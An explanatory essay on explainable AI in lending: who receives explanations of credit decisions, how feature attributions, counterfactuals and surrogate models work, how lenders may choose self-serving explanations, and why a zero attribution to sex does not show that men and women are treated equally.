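# Whose needs explanations of AI systems serve: stakeholder power and the manipulation of explanations

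## The people around an automated decision and the explanations they are given

Many lenders use a statistical model to decide who gets a loan. The model turns facts about an applicant, such as her income, her age and the balance of her account, into a score. The lender accepts applicants whose score reaches a threshold and refuses the rest. Some of these models are simple enough for a loan officer to work through by hand. Others combine dozens or hundreds of inputs in ways that even their builders cannot follow. Explainable AI is the field of research that tries to make such models understandable. Engineers use its methods to find faults in a model, and lenders can also use them to explain decisions to customers.

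The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, in *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), found that 54% of the financial firms it surveyed had at least begun to pilot AI for credit risk modelling. Of the regulators who answered, 56% counted opacity among the top risks.

A hypothetical lender has 1,000 applicants, 500 men and 500 women. One of the women it refuses is 32 years old, earns 50,000 dollars a year and has 4,000 dollars in her current account. These details come from *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026), which uses such an applicant to examine what people read into an explanation. She asks the lender why it refused her.

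### The parties

Weller (2017), in *Transparency*, distinguishes the developer, who builds a system, from the deployer, who owns it and puts it to use. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, add the decision subject, about whom the system makes a decision, and the examiner, an outsider who investigates decisions or explanations on her behalf. In the loan case their positions look roughly like this:

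| Party | Controls | Knows | Wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | the type of model, the training data, the documentation | how the team built and tested the model | a model that works and sells |
| Deployer (the lender) | the threshold, the explanation method, the wording of the letter | who applied, who got a loan, who repaid | profitable loans and few disputes |
| Decision subject (the applicant) | what she puts in her application, and whether she complains | her own circumstances and whatever the lender tells her | a loan, or a reason she can act on or contest |
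| Examiner (an auditor, regulator or court expert) | which tests to run | as much as her access to the system allows | a finding that stands up |

Whoever produces the explanation is its provider, and whoever gets it is its recipient. Here the lender is the provider, and the recipient may be the applicant herself or an examiner.

Bordt and colleagues treat developer and deployer as a single "creator" because their interests usually align, but the two often differ in what they know about the system. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, another UK regulator, surveyed British firms for the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems these firms considered most important, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). Only 24% of the firms said they understood those systems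 in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances. The figures are self-reported by about 100 firms and are not specific to lending. Still, a lender that answers an applicant may well be relaying a supplier's account of a model that its own staff do not understand.

The parties also disagree about who should be responsible for such a system. In the survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 38% of regulators placed primary responsibility on the financial institution, compared with 18% of industry respondents and 16% of AI vendors.

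The applicant is in the worst position. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) points out that developers and the staff who validate models typically get tools that expose a model's internals, while applicants, patients and defendants often get a vague rationale. The applicant also sees only her own decision, while the lender sees many, and some kinds of unfairness show up only when many decisions are compared.

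### The demographic parity gap

Suppose the lender accepts 400 of the 500 men (80%) and 200 of the 500 women (40%). The demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions, so here it is 40 percentage points. If the gap were zero, the lender would accept men and women at the same rate.

Demographic parity is a criterion of group fairness. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2024) describes group fairness criteria as requiring some form of parity between demographic groups. A gap of 40 points does not show why the rates differ. The men and women who applied may differ in income or past repayment, and people disagree about whether such differences would excuse the gap.

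Anyone with a list of the decisions and each applicant's sex can compute the gap between men and women without explaining any individual decision. The refused woman has no such list. The lender turned down 400 people, 300 of them women, but she could not learn about the other 299 women from a letter about her account balance.

### Three kinds of explanation

A *feature attribution* gives each input a share of the credit or blame for one decision. In a letter, it might read, "Your low account balance counted most against you, and your income counted a little." The two best-known methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME makes small changes to the applicant's data, records how the score changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. SHAP compares her with a set of other people, the reference dataset. It swaps her values for theirs in many combinations and credits each input with its average effect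 on the score.

The averaging matters when two inputs act together. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine a procedure that a US bank proposed for choosing the "principal reasons" that American lenders must give to people they refuse. The procedure ranks the possible reasons using a method related to SHAP. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments raise it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5, each independently. The method averages over both orders in which the two interacting factors could enter the calculation. The first to enter adds nothing and the second adds 4, so each gets an average of 2.

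A notice with room for two reasons therefore lists late payments and inquiries. If the applicant could correct either her short history or her heavy credit use, her score would fall by 4, a bigger improvement than she would get from correcting either reason in the notice. If the figure for her credit use is a clerical error, the notice gives her no reason to check it. Ranking the factors by the effect of correcting each one alone does not solve the problem, because when either of two faults is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting one leaves the penalty in place. The ranking would then show neither fault as having any effect.

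A *counterfactual explanation* states what would have had to be different for the decision to change, as in "You would have received the loan if your account had held 14,000 dollars." A program finds one by searching for a set of values close to the applicant's own that the model would accept. People like this form because it sounds like advice. Günther and colleagues describe how the refused woman might use it. She works out that if she raises her income to 55,000 dollars, she can save 5,000 a year and have the missing 10,000 at 34.

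She assumes that more money never hurts an application, so a higher income or a balance above 14,000 would also be enough, and that the advice will still hold when she is two years older. The lender's counterfactual supports neither assumption. She would probably be right if the model were simple. In a complicated model, the region of accepted applicants can have gaps and irregular boundaries, so a person who goes slightly past the suggested point, or gets older while working towards it, can be refused again. The counterfactual was correct on the day the lender sent it, but she cannot tell which kind of model the lender uses.

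Günther and colleagues want providers to carry that burden. Under their proposal, a lender would attach a card to its advice stating when the advice holds. In their example, which uses a model trained on German credit data, the advice is to have savings of 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, any larger sum also works as long as the applicant does not open a checking account, but a change of job may alter the result.

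A *surrogate model* is a simple, readable model fitted to imitate a complicated one and shown in its place. The lender runs the complicated model on, say, 1,000 applicants, records the decisions, and fits a few rules that reproduce them as closely as possible. One rule might read: "We refuse applicants who earn less than 60,000 dollars and have less than 14,000 dollars in their account." An attribution or a counterfactual concerns one person's case, whereas a rule like this purports to describe how the lender treats everyone. The surrogate's fidelity is the share of cases in which it gives the same decision as the complicated model. If the rules match the model for 950 of the 1,000 applicants, fidelity is 95%, and for the other 50 the rules give a decision that the lender did not make. Even if every decision matched, the complicated model could have reached them on other grounds.

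### Models that people can read directly

Attributions, counterfactuals and surrogates are all post-hoc explanations, which the provider computes after the fact for a model that is not itself readable. Bordt and colleagues note that these explanations are attractive to lenders because they do not limit how complicated the model may be or require the lender to disclose it.

The alternative is a model whose workings serve as the explanation. The classic example is a scorecard, which might give 30 points for an income above 45,000 dollars and 10 points for a balance below 5,000, with a pass mark of 60. The refused woman could add up her own points and see that she was 20 short. Most scorecards come from logistic regression, a statistical method that gives each input a fixed weight and adds up the results. According to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*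 (2026), scorecards were the industry default by the 1990s and still are in regulated retail lending.

The usual argument for less readable models is that they are more accurate. The same paper cites a 2015 benchmark in which Lessmann and colleagues compared 41 methods on several credit datasets. Methods that combine many models beat the rest by 3 to 5 points of AUC, a measure of how reliably a model ranks people who default as riskier than people who repay. That is an advantage for a lender with a large loan book, but newer readable models may have removed most of it. One of these, the explainable boosting machine, learns a separate curve for each input and adds the curves together, so a person can plot and inspect each one. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) describes its accuracy as comparable to that of leading opaque methods. A large test outside lending,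 using health survey data, also found little difference. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports an accuracy score of 0.843 for the boosting machine and between 0.843 and 0.844 for four opaque alternatives. A lender that justifies an unreadable model by its accuracy should have to show the difference on its own data.

A readable model does not help someone who never sees it. A lender can keep an easily understood scorecard private and send the applicant one vague sentence of explanation.

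### When provider and recipient want different things

Bordt and colleagues call a context cooperative when everyone involved wants the same thing, and adversarial when their interests conflict. A company that debugs its own model works in a cooperative context. Weller gives the example of an image classifier that appears to tell wolves from huskies but relies on the snow in the background. The developers want to know this so they can fix the model before it misclassifies a wolf on grass. If one explanation method misses the problem, they will happily try another.

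When a bank refuses a customer, she may want to contest the decision as discriminatory, and anything true that the bank tells her about its model could help her do so. Bordt and colleagues conclude that the bank has no incentive to offer real insight and has good reason to make its decision incontestable. The bank can usually choose which explanation to give, since their experiments produced many different explanations for the same decision.

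They also doubt that the hope of earning trust will keep the bank honest. People learn to trust an adviser whose explanations keep proving right, and an adviser who expects to meet them again has a reason to be careful. But a refused applicant typically gets one letter and has no way to test what it says.

"No incentive" seems a little strong, because American law requires the stated reasons to be accurate, and a lender loses business when an error in someone's file makes it refuse a good customer. The woman and the lender are more or less on the same side about whether her file contains an error, but not about the 40-point gap. The same two parties can therefore be in a cooperative context for one question and an adversarial one for the next, and people should know which applies before they trust the answer.

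### Who decides what the others see

Deck and colleagues, who surveyed 175 articles and sorted the claims about explanations and fairness into seven types, describe the underlying problem as one of power. The people who report on a system's fairness, such as its developers, decide how transparent the system will be and in what respects, which shapes how other people, most of them less powerful, see it. Many of those people have no access to the system themselves and must rely on the information selected for them. Because explanations can also mislead, Deck and colleagues ask for explicit statements of who the recipients are, what their needs and objectives are, and which value judgements went into the method.

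The selection can work against the recipient even when everything in it is true. Weller separates the audience of an explanation from its beneficiary. If a letter makes a refused customer feel comfortable enough to stay with the bank, she is its audience but the bank benefits. Weller also warns that a deployer may choose, from a large set of faithful explanations, one that suits its own goals. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) lists five purposes of explanations, including winning acceptance for a system and revealing faulty reasoning so that someone can correct it. A lender that writes to win acceptance has little reason to mention faults in its system's reasoning.

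An explanation may also comfort people when it contains little information. Weller describes an experiment in which researchers tried to jump the queue at a busy library copier. When they gave no reason, 60% of people let them in. When they said they were in a rush, 94% did, and when they said only that they had to make copies, which was no reason to jump the queue, 93% did. But this was a small favour, and people probably look harder at the reason they are given for being refused a loan.

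Commissioning, producing or judging an explanation therefore begins with identifying the recipient and her needs. The next steps are to state the fairness question precisely enough to answer it, and then to establish what the law entitles her to learn. Both must be settled before anyone can say what the developer's choices have hidden from her, and whether a provider has manipulated the explanation to make the system look fair. Language models need separate treatment at this point because they can write explanations of their own decisions. An examiner can then use whatever access she has to check the explanation. The last step is to test it with the people who will receive it, since they may be unable to use even an accurate explanation.

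## Deciding who an explanation is for and what that person needs

A lender that decides to explain its credit model "to customers" has not decided much. A refused customer may want to check her file for mistakes, get a loan next year, or take the lender to court, and each of these calls for different information. Before choosing between, say, a feature attribution and a counterfactual, whoever commissions the explanation should answer four questions about the recipient:

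1. What is her role in relation to the system?
2. What does she already know about models, about lending and about her own circumstances?
3. What does she want to do: fix the model, rely on it, contest a decision, improve her chances, or regulate the lender?
4. What power does she have to do it?

The answers belong in the written commission, so that someone can later check the explanation against them. Researchers have proposed several schemes for finding the answers, but each works well for only some of the questions.

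### The recipient's role

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) argue in *Interpretable to Whom?* that nobody should call a system interpretable without saying to whom. Besides decision subjects and examiners, they distinguish four other roles. Creators own or build the system, operators feed it inputs and receive its outputs, and executors make decisions using those outputs. Data subjects are the people whose personal data trained the system. One person can hold several of these roles.

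In the loan example, the operators are the staff who deal with customers, and the executors are the senior employees who set the rules for turning a score into a decision. The loan officer, who only passes on the result, may be able to say which facts counted against an applicant, but probably not why the lender refuses everyone below a certain score. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (2024) describes a similar split in employment services. An organisation adopts a system to serve an aim such as lower unemployment, and a caseworker who knows the labour market but not the algorithm then decides what each job-seeker gets.

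It is easy to forget data subjects, such as the lender's former customers, whose repayment records trained its model. They may never receive a decision from the model, so an explanation of a decision is no use to them. Tomsett and colleagues conclude that data subjects need information about the system's data and workings instead.

Identifying people's roles also helps predict conflicts over explanations. An applicant may want to know how to get a better risk score, while the lender may worry that she will game the system if she understands it too well.

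### What the recipient knows

A person's role is a weaker guide to what she can understand. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, point out that some schemes would class both a doctor and a patient as "consumers" of a diagnostic model. They also object to schemes that rank people on a single scale from novice to expert. Their framework separates three types of knowledge: formal knowledge from study, instrumental knowledge from using tools, and personal knowledge from experience. A person can have each type of knowledge about machine learning, the subject of the data, and the wider social setting.

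By this account, the refused applicant has relevant knowledge even if she knows nothing about machine learning. She knows why her account held only 4,000 dollars that month (perhaps she had just paid a deposit on a flat), and she may also know how banks have treated people in her neighbourhood. Suresh and colleagues would call an explanation of a loan model incomplete if it left out such history. They give the example of redlining, the American practice of denying credit to whole districts, often because of their residents' race.

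*Beyond Technocratic XAI* rates customers and patients "low" on both technical knowledge and knowledge of the field. That rating is fair for a loan applicant's knowledge of underwriting, but a designer who takes it literally will write a letter that informs the applicant without asking her for anything. If the letter lists the facts the lender used, she can correct any that are wrong.

### What the recipient wants to do

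Suresh and colleagues separate people's aims from their job titles and knowledge. They list seven objectives: to improve a model, check that it complies with rules, decide how to act on its output, justify an action to someone else, find out how one's data are used, learn about a subject, and contest a decision. They also list smaller tasks that serve these objectives, such as judging whether one prediction is reliable or detecting discrimination. The same task can serve several objectives. For example, an applicant who contests a refusal and a compliance officer who reviews the model both need to detect discrimination, though not necessarily the same kind.

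Identifying people by what they want from an explanation, rather than by their titles, brings in people a designer might otherwise overlook. Lawyers, judges and activists may want to contest decisions that were not about them. Applicants may spot errors that developers miss, partly because developers rarely suffer the consequences.

The list has no separate entry for improving one's chances, which falls under deciding how to act on the output. In lending, that aim should be kept separate from contesting the decision. The lender's counterfactual about 14,000 dollars helps an applicant who accepts the refusal and plans to try again, but it does little for someone who thinks the refusal was wrong given the facts at the time. She needs to see those facts, the rule the lender applied to them, and perhaps how it treated similar people. A lender that offers only advice on improvement in effect decides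 for her that she should try again rather than contest the refusal.

*What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) presents a conceptual model of how an explanation is supposed to meet any of these needs. *Explainability as a Requirement for Hardware* (2023) summarises the model as a chain in which a method supplies information, the information helps a person understand the system, and her understanding helps to satisfy a need. A commissioner can ask where the chain is likely to break. The letter may contain the wrong information, the person reading it may misunderstand it, or she may understand it perfectly and be no better off.

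In this model, satisfying a need also has two sides: the system having the quality a person cares about, and the person being able to judge whether it does. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a review for the construction industry, gives the example of a site manager who wants to assess whether a safety system's output is accurate and reliable. For the refused woman, the quality might be fairness. An explanation could help her judge whether the lender treats men and women fairly, but it would not make the lender do so or close the 40-point gap in acceptance rates.

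People often cannot say what kind of explanation they want. *How to choose an Explainability Method?* (2021) reports that several researchers advise asking them what they are trying to achieve before choosing a technique. For example, "What will you do after you read this letter?" is a better interview question than "Would you like a SHAP plot?"

### Whether the recipient can act on it

These schemes cover power in less detail, though it often determines whether an explanation is worth having. An applicant who finds an error needs a way to correct it, and if she finds an injustice, she needs someone with the authority to reverse the decision. Her legal rights are a separate matter, but a lender can grant more than the law requires. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* warns that institutions often give people enough information to comply with a decision but too little to challenge it.

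Sending more information does not fix this by itself. In *AI Transparency in Practice*, a study for the Mozilla Foundation, Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky (2023) warn that disclosure can shift responsibility onto the people a decision affects. A lender does this if it sends every applicant 60 attributions and later tells them they could have objected. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky suggest that some information should go to a delegate whose interests match the person's own. Car buyers, for instance, leave the assessment of crash safety to standards and regulatory bodies. In the loan case, giving the lender's acceptance rates for men and women to an examiner might do more good than putting them in a letter to the applicant, provided the examiner is willing to act on them.

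In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, designers first decide who an explanation is for, then what to explain and how to deliver it. An explanation can cover one decision or the whole model, and it can describe how inputs influence the output or how the model works internally. Designers also have to consider how much access they have to the model and how much computing the method needs. They can present the result as numbers, pictures, text or an interactive tool. For decision subjects, the paper favours counterfactuals and plain language.

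Its worked example concerns a hospital model that predicts which heart-failure patients will return within 30 days. The designers choose the clinician as the recipient of the explanation. Because she must decide quickly about one patient, and the hospital has little money for computing, they choose SHAP and show her a ranked bar chart. Each step is sensible, but the patient receives no explanation, and the paper points out that choosing the clinician had already pushed the patient aside. A commissioner can guard against this by listing everyone with a stake before choosing a recipient, and by recording who will get no explanation and why.

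### Whom explanations serve in practice

Early research found that explanations of AI systems mainly benefited engineers. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with about 50 people from some 30 organisations. Around 20 were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. The other 30 or so described how their organisations used them, and most of those organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice. The paper tabulates eight uses. Engineers received the explanations in five of them, loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators received them in the other three, and no applicants or patients received any. One organisation computed counterfactuals about access to Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, and even these went to engineers.

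The interviewees had reasons for keeping explanations within their organisations. Some explanations contradicted experts' judgement because the model had picked up chance correlations. Realistic counterfactuals were hard to compute, and some explanations could leak private data. Many organisations also had no clear idea why they wanted explanations.

All this predates the present generation of AI systems and much of the law that now applies to them, but later studies found a similar pattern. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky surveyed 52 builders of AI systems and interviewed seven more, all with experience of making AI transparent. In answer to a question about what they gave clients and experts, 26 people described things such as reports, breakdowns of decisions and data descriptions. Only one person answered the question about what they gave the individuals affected by a decision, and said only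 that such people generally cannot debug a system. None of the 26 who took that part of the survey described any way of informing watchdogs such as campaign groups.

A missing answer does not prove that an organisation gives people nothing, and only 19 respondents finished the survey's 48 questions. But the researchers had sought out builders who already worked on transparency, so a random sample would probably have produced worse results. Complying with the law was among the respondents' least common motives, though new legislation may since have changed that.

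Professionals who do receive explanations often want something else. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, interviewed 18 experienced professionals who had built or used AI or autonomous systems, and used the results to write a "Playbook" of what different recipients need. Only about half said that they always wanted explanations or needed better ones. Several did not care how the system worked. Others wanted to know what data it was trained on and where it fails, to try it on unusual cases, or to explain it to someone else. Many wanted to talk to a person who understood it. One described going past the sales staff to sit beside a developer and ask "dumb questions". An applicant who has been refused a loan can hardly do that, but the lender could give her the phone number of someone who knows the model.

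Language models involve a wider range of insiders, and fairness is still not prominent among the needs they report. For *Understanding Stakeholders' Perceptions and Needs Across the LLM Supply Chain*, Balayn, Corti and colleagues (2024) interviewed 71 people connected with ten private organisations, including engineers, designers, managers, lawyers and risk staff. When describing the information they needed, 53% of participants mentioned the design decisions behind a model and 47% the reasons for its outputs, but only 2% mentioned measures of fairness. This may understate their interest, because participants tended to treat ethical questions as a general concern separate from explainability, and one participant thought that a transparent system was bound to be fair. End users made up only 2% of participants, which is one or two people, and all of them wanted to know who had made the model.

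Even research on what people need from explanations leans towards the people who build or buy the systems. *The Thousand Faces of Explainable AI Along the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (2023) reports 36 interviews about industrial automation and autonomous vehicles, of which 19 were with data scientists and one was with an expert from the field of application. Hoffman and colleagues interviewed no one in the position of a refused applicant.

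### What affected people ask

Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024), in *Information That Matters*, did ask people in that position. They showed each of 24 participants, who all had little or no experience of AI, one of two systems. Job-seekers and job counsellors saw an algorithm designed for the Austrian employment service to predict job-seekers' chances of finding work. The other group, mostly retired people and care workers, saw a wristband that detects falls and monitors older people's sleep, movement and eating.

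Each participant had to vote on whether to adopt the system. Before voting, they had 30 minutes to question a researcher, who answered aloud from prepared information. For the first 15 minutes, they asked whatever came to mind. Then they received a list of questions about AI that earlier researchers had gathered from designers and developers.

Like the professionals, participants asked what data the system used and what mistakes it was likely to make. They also asked why anyone wanted to deploy it, who was responsible, what would happen afterwards, how people could misuse it, and whether deploying it was right. None of their questions about the system's context or use was on the professionals' list. People who saw high risks asked more about the intentions behind the system, while those who saw low risks asked how it worked. Eleven of the 12 people who considered the wristband voted for it,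 while the vote on the employment algorithm was six to five against.

The employment algorithm was a logistic regression, the same readable method that most credit scorecards use. Anyone could in principle have inspected its weights, but they would not have shown a job-seeker why the agency wanted to sort people by their prospects. Similarly, a feature attribution would not show the refused applicant who set the threshold or who can overrule the model.

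The referendum probably encouraged people to think like citizens. Someone who has just lost a loan may start with her own case and consider the lender's motives later, if at all. The sample is also small. Still, the study gives the lender a good reason to add a few lines about purpose and responsibility to the letter, which would cost almost nothing.

Participants became more confident after hearing the answers, but they had trouble finding the information they needed and judging how well they understood it. Some tried to rely on others to understand it for them. A person's confidence is therefore weak evidence that an explanation has met their need.

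Less evidence exists on what changes when such people help design explanations. In the Mozilla survey, 15 of 16 respondents said that they involved end users in design, testing or development. But the survey defines "end users" as the consumers of a product and puts people subject to a decision in a separate category, so the figure is weak evidence about applicants. Schmude and colleagues describe two earlier studies that consulted recipients. In one, lay users preferred pictures to text but misread the pictures, so the researchers built a format that combined both. In the other, researchers interviewed users and experts about a robo-adviser, a program that gives financial advice, and designed explanations around their needs. In a large survey that tested these explanations, the ones based on SHAP did not improve understanding. Consultation changed the design in both cases but did not guarantee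 that the explanations worked. It is much harder to find cases in which applicants have changed what a lender discloses or who hears their appeals.

Asking people what they want can also miss needs they don't know they have. Some of the deployers whom Balayn and colleagues interviewed did not know what harm their systems might do, and so could not ask about it. The refused woman is likewise unlikely to request acceptance rates for men and women if nothing has made her suspect a gap. To find out what she needs, a lender could show her questions that other applicants, lawyers and regulators have asked, much as Schmude and colleagues did in their second 15 minutes.

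### One refused loan and four recipients

For the woman with 4,000 dollars in her account, the answers might look like this:

| Recipient | Knows | Wants to | Can | Needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | her own finances, little about credit models | find errors, contest the refusal, or get a loan later | correct her data, complain, reapply, go elsewhere | the facts the lender used, the reasons that decided her case, what would change the result and for how long, and the name of someone who can reverse it |
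| Loan officer | lending and the customer, little about machine learning | decide whether to rely on the score, and justify the result to her | query the score, or overrule it if the lender allows | the main reasons in lending terms, warnings when a score is unreliable, and the rules for overruling it |
| Lender's engineer | the model and its data, nothing about the applicant beyond her file | find and fix faults | change the model or propose changes | attributions across many cases, error rates by group, and a record of successful complaints |
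| Regulator | the law and other lenders' practices | check that the lender complies | demand records and order changes | decisions on all 1,000 applicants by sex, the reasons for the choice of model and threshold, and proof that the letters match the model |

A single explanation is hard to give partly because the regulator and the engineer need to see patterns across many cases, while the applicant needs to understand her own. The lender should not send her the files of the other 999 people. But it could tell her the acceptance rates for men and women without revealing anything about an individual, so privacy would not explain leaving those rates out.

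Too much detail can also be an obstacle. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* describes a rejected loan applicant who is given the top 100 inputs to the decision, when an extra 200 dollars of income would have secured her the loan. An engineer looking for a fault in the system might want all 100.

The loan officer needs yet another kind of explanation, because he has to decide whether to endorse the score. Under the Austrian scheme, counsellors could overrule the algorithm but had to give a reason. If a lender adopts the same rule, an officer under time pressure will find it easier to accept the score than to write a justification. An explanation that lists only the reasons for refusal will make accepting it even easier. To use his discretion, he also needs to see the evidence against the score, such as a missing record or an unusual case.

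Lenders and loan applicants can have conflicting interests in what an explanation should include. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* counts it as a defect when an explanation reveals proprietary information, for example by telling an applicant that an income above 3,000 dollars would have got her the loan. To the applicant, that figure is the most useful part. If the lender fears that people will borrow money from a relative for a week to inflate their balance, it could look at the average balance over six months and still tell applicants truthfully what counts.

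Hoffman and colleagues describe an IBM demonstration that explains a loan model through separate interfaces for the bank's customer, the loan officer and the data scientist, but has none for the regulator. Separate versions also allow a lender to give people different reasons for the same decision. If the lender's letter to an applicant gives her balance as the reason, but the engineer's records show that her income decided the matter, someone outside the lender should be able to find out. The lender should therefore keep all versions of an explanation with the decision they describe.

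### People who do not fit the list

Suresh and colleagues object to role-based schemes like this four-row table because people change roles, and even someone who stays in one role needs different things as she becomes familiar with a system. Suppose the applicant first wants to know how much to save. Then she learns that a male colleague with the same income and balance got a loan, so she wants to contest the refusal. If she hires a lawyer, he needs much of what an examiner needs. A lender that works from a fixed list may answer all three requests with the same savings advice.

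Hoffman and colleagues found that nearly all their interviewees had experience of more than one role, and that people in different roles sometimes wanted the same explanation. The researchers doubt that it is practical to assign one form of explanation to each group.

A list can also leave people out. The four groups in *Beyond Technocratic XAI* are developers, operators, validators and subjects, so former customers whose data trained the model have no obvious place. Tomsett and colleagues include those customers but have no role for bystanders. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) describes the IEEE P7001 standard, which includes bystanders, accident investigators, lawyers and expert witnesses. The applicant's husband, who would have shared the house, could be missing from several of these lists.

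*Beyond Technocratic XAI* replies that its groups describe perspectives and are meant as guidance. A developer who audits a model takes a validator's perspective during the audit and should get a validator's explanation. This handles overlap well, since one person can receive two explanations, but it does not help people whose perspective nobody thought to include.

The framework by Suresh and colleagues is more flexible, but it pairs nine combinations of knowledge with seven objectives, and a lender won't write a separate letter for each of the 63 pairs. A workable compromise is to prepare a few explanations and label them by what the reader wants to do: "if you think we have a fact wrong", "if you want to apply again", "if you think the decision was unfair". Anyone with a stake in the decision could ask for any of them, subject to other people's privacy, without proving which group they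 belong to. The lender would also log questions that its explanations don't answer, and revise the set when the same question recurs. An examiner should be able to read that log, because the lender has an interest in overlooking awkward questions.

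## Stating which fairness question the explanation must answer

If a lender's refusal letter has a section headed "if you think the decision was unfair", that section needs to address a specific question about fairness. A woman who was refused a loan may suspect that the lender accepts fewer women than men, that it holds women to a different standard, or that it holds everyone to a standard that disadvantages women. Each suspicion calls for different evidence. A lender that promises explanations only "to ensure fairness" can choose to answer whichever question suits it best.

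### Seven claims about explanations and fairness

Deck and colleagues found the same vagueness in research. In September 2022 they searched for articles published since 2016 that dealt with both explanations and fairness, and narrowed 1,003 records to 122. Following the references to and from those articles brought the total to 175. They recorded what each article claimed explanations do for fairness, noted the evidence for each claim, and regrouped the claims until every one fitted one of seven categories.

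| Claim: explanations... | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| help achieve fairness, in no particular sense | people find it hard to call a decision fair if they cannot understand it | acceptance rates can show equal outcomes without any explanation, and a fully transparent model can still be unfair |
| let people report whether a model meets a formal fairness standard | LIME and SHAP can show whether a model relies on sex or race | reliance on sex is a poor guide to differences between groups, and providers can manipulate the result |
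| let people find the sources of unfairness | some methods divide a gap between groups among the inputs | someone must first define unfairness, and causal methods need strong assumptions |
| let people reduce unfairness | developers can drop an input or retrain the model with a penalty for using it | other inputs may carry the same information, and erasing real differences between groups can make a model worse for the minority |
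| help people judge fairness for themselves | some explanations have helped people recognise unfair models | a person who sees one explanation cannot tell whether it is true |
| make people see a system as fairer | people often feel better informed after an explanation | they may come to trust an unfair system |
| let people build their own ideas of fairness into decisions | users and experts can suggest changes or overrule a result | LIME and SHAP give them few useful cues, and people often follow bad advice or reject good advice |

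The claim that explanations help find sources of unfairness seems to hold up best, provided someone has settled what counts as unfair. Explanations may also make people see a system as fairer, but it is odd to count this as a benefit. If the lender discriminates, a customer whose opinion of it improves after reading her letter is worse off. Deck and colleagues propose instead that people should see a system as fair if, and only if, it is.

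### Outcomes, procedures and perceptions

Much of the confusion clears up once the commissioner separates three things that people mean by fairness.

Fairness of outcomes concerns who gets loans. An auditor can measure it by counting decisions, so some of the researchers in the survey argue that auditors who care only about outcomes don't need explanations.

Procedural fairness concerns how the lender reaches its decisions: which facts it uses, whether it applies the same standard to everyone, and whether it corrects mistakes. Explanations are more useful here. A scorecard shows the actual steps from application to result. LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals show only how the result responds when the inputs change, which reveals less about the process than researchers often assume. None of these explanations can cover all of procedural fairness. Deck and colleagues cite six requirements listed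 by the psychologist Gerald Leventhal, one of which is that people can get a wrong decision corrected. That takes an appeals process, which an attribution cannot provide.

Perceived fairness is an opinion, so measuring it means asking people. An explanation can raise or lower it, by reassuring an applicant that the lender took her seriously or by showing her a rule she finds objectionable. Experiments on this effect belong with tests of explanations on the people who receive them.

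People who commission an explanation should therefore ask a question such as "Does the lender accept women as often as men?", "Would it have treated a man with the same application differently?" or "Why does it accept fewer women?" They should not ask for an explanation that "demonstrates fairness".

### Why a zero attribution to sex does not show equal treatment

Suppose the lender replaces its model with a single rule that accepts applicants who work full-time and refuses those who work part-time. The rule does not use the applicant's sex. Of the 500 women, 200 work full-time, compared with 400 of the 500 men. The lender therefore accepts 40% of the women and 80% of the men, the same 40-point gap as before.

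A woman who works part-time is refused a loan and asks for a feature attribution. Changing her sex would never change the decision, so SHAP gives sex an attribution of zero and attributes the refusal entirely to her working hours. This describes the rule correctly, and the lender could truthfully add, "Your sex played no part in our decision," even though a woman would be half as likely as a man to get a loan.

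The reason is *redundant encoding*, which means that other inputs correlate with a protected characteristic and so carry information about it. Guessing that every part-timer is a woman and every full-timer a man would be correct for 700 of the 1,000 applicants. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) also predicted people's sex or race from the other inputs in four widely used real datasets, and did significantly better than chance in all four.

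Some versions of SHAP would give the woman's sex a nonzero share. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) defines SHAP using the average result for people who share the facts considered so far. The lender accepts 60% of all applicants. If the calculation considers the woman's sex first, her expected chance of acceptance falls from 60% to 40%, and her hours then take it to zero. If it considers her hours first, her chance falls straight to zero and her sex adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives sex a share of 10 points and hours a share of 50. So for the same rule and the same applicant, the share attributed to sex can be zero or 10 points, depending on the version of SHAP, and neither figure matches the 40-point gap.

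Conversely, a rule can use sex openly and still produce no gap in acceptance rates. Suppose the lender also accepts the 200 part-time women who have savings, but no part-time men. It now accepts 400 women and 400 men, 80% of each. A part-time man with savings would learn from a counterfactual explanation that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman.

Attribution to a protected characteristic is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a disparity between groups. The full-time rule produces a disparity without any attribution to sex, while the rule with the exception produces no disparity even though it leads to attributions to sex. Some of the articles that Deck and colleagues reviewed nevertheless treat a low attribution as a guarantee of demographic parity. Others define an algorithm as fair if it does not explicitly use protected characteristics (*fairness through unawareness*),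 a definition that the lender's full-time rule would meet.

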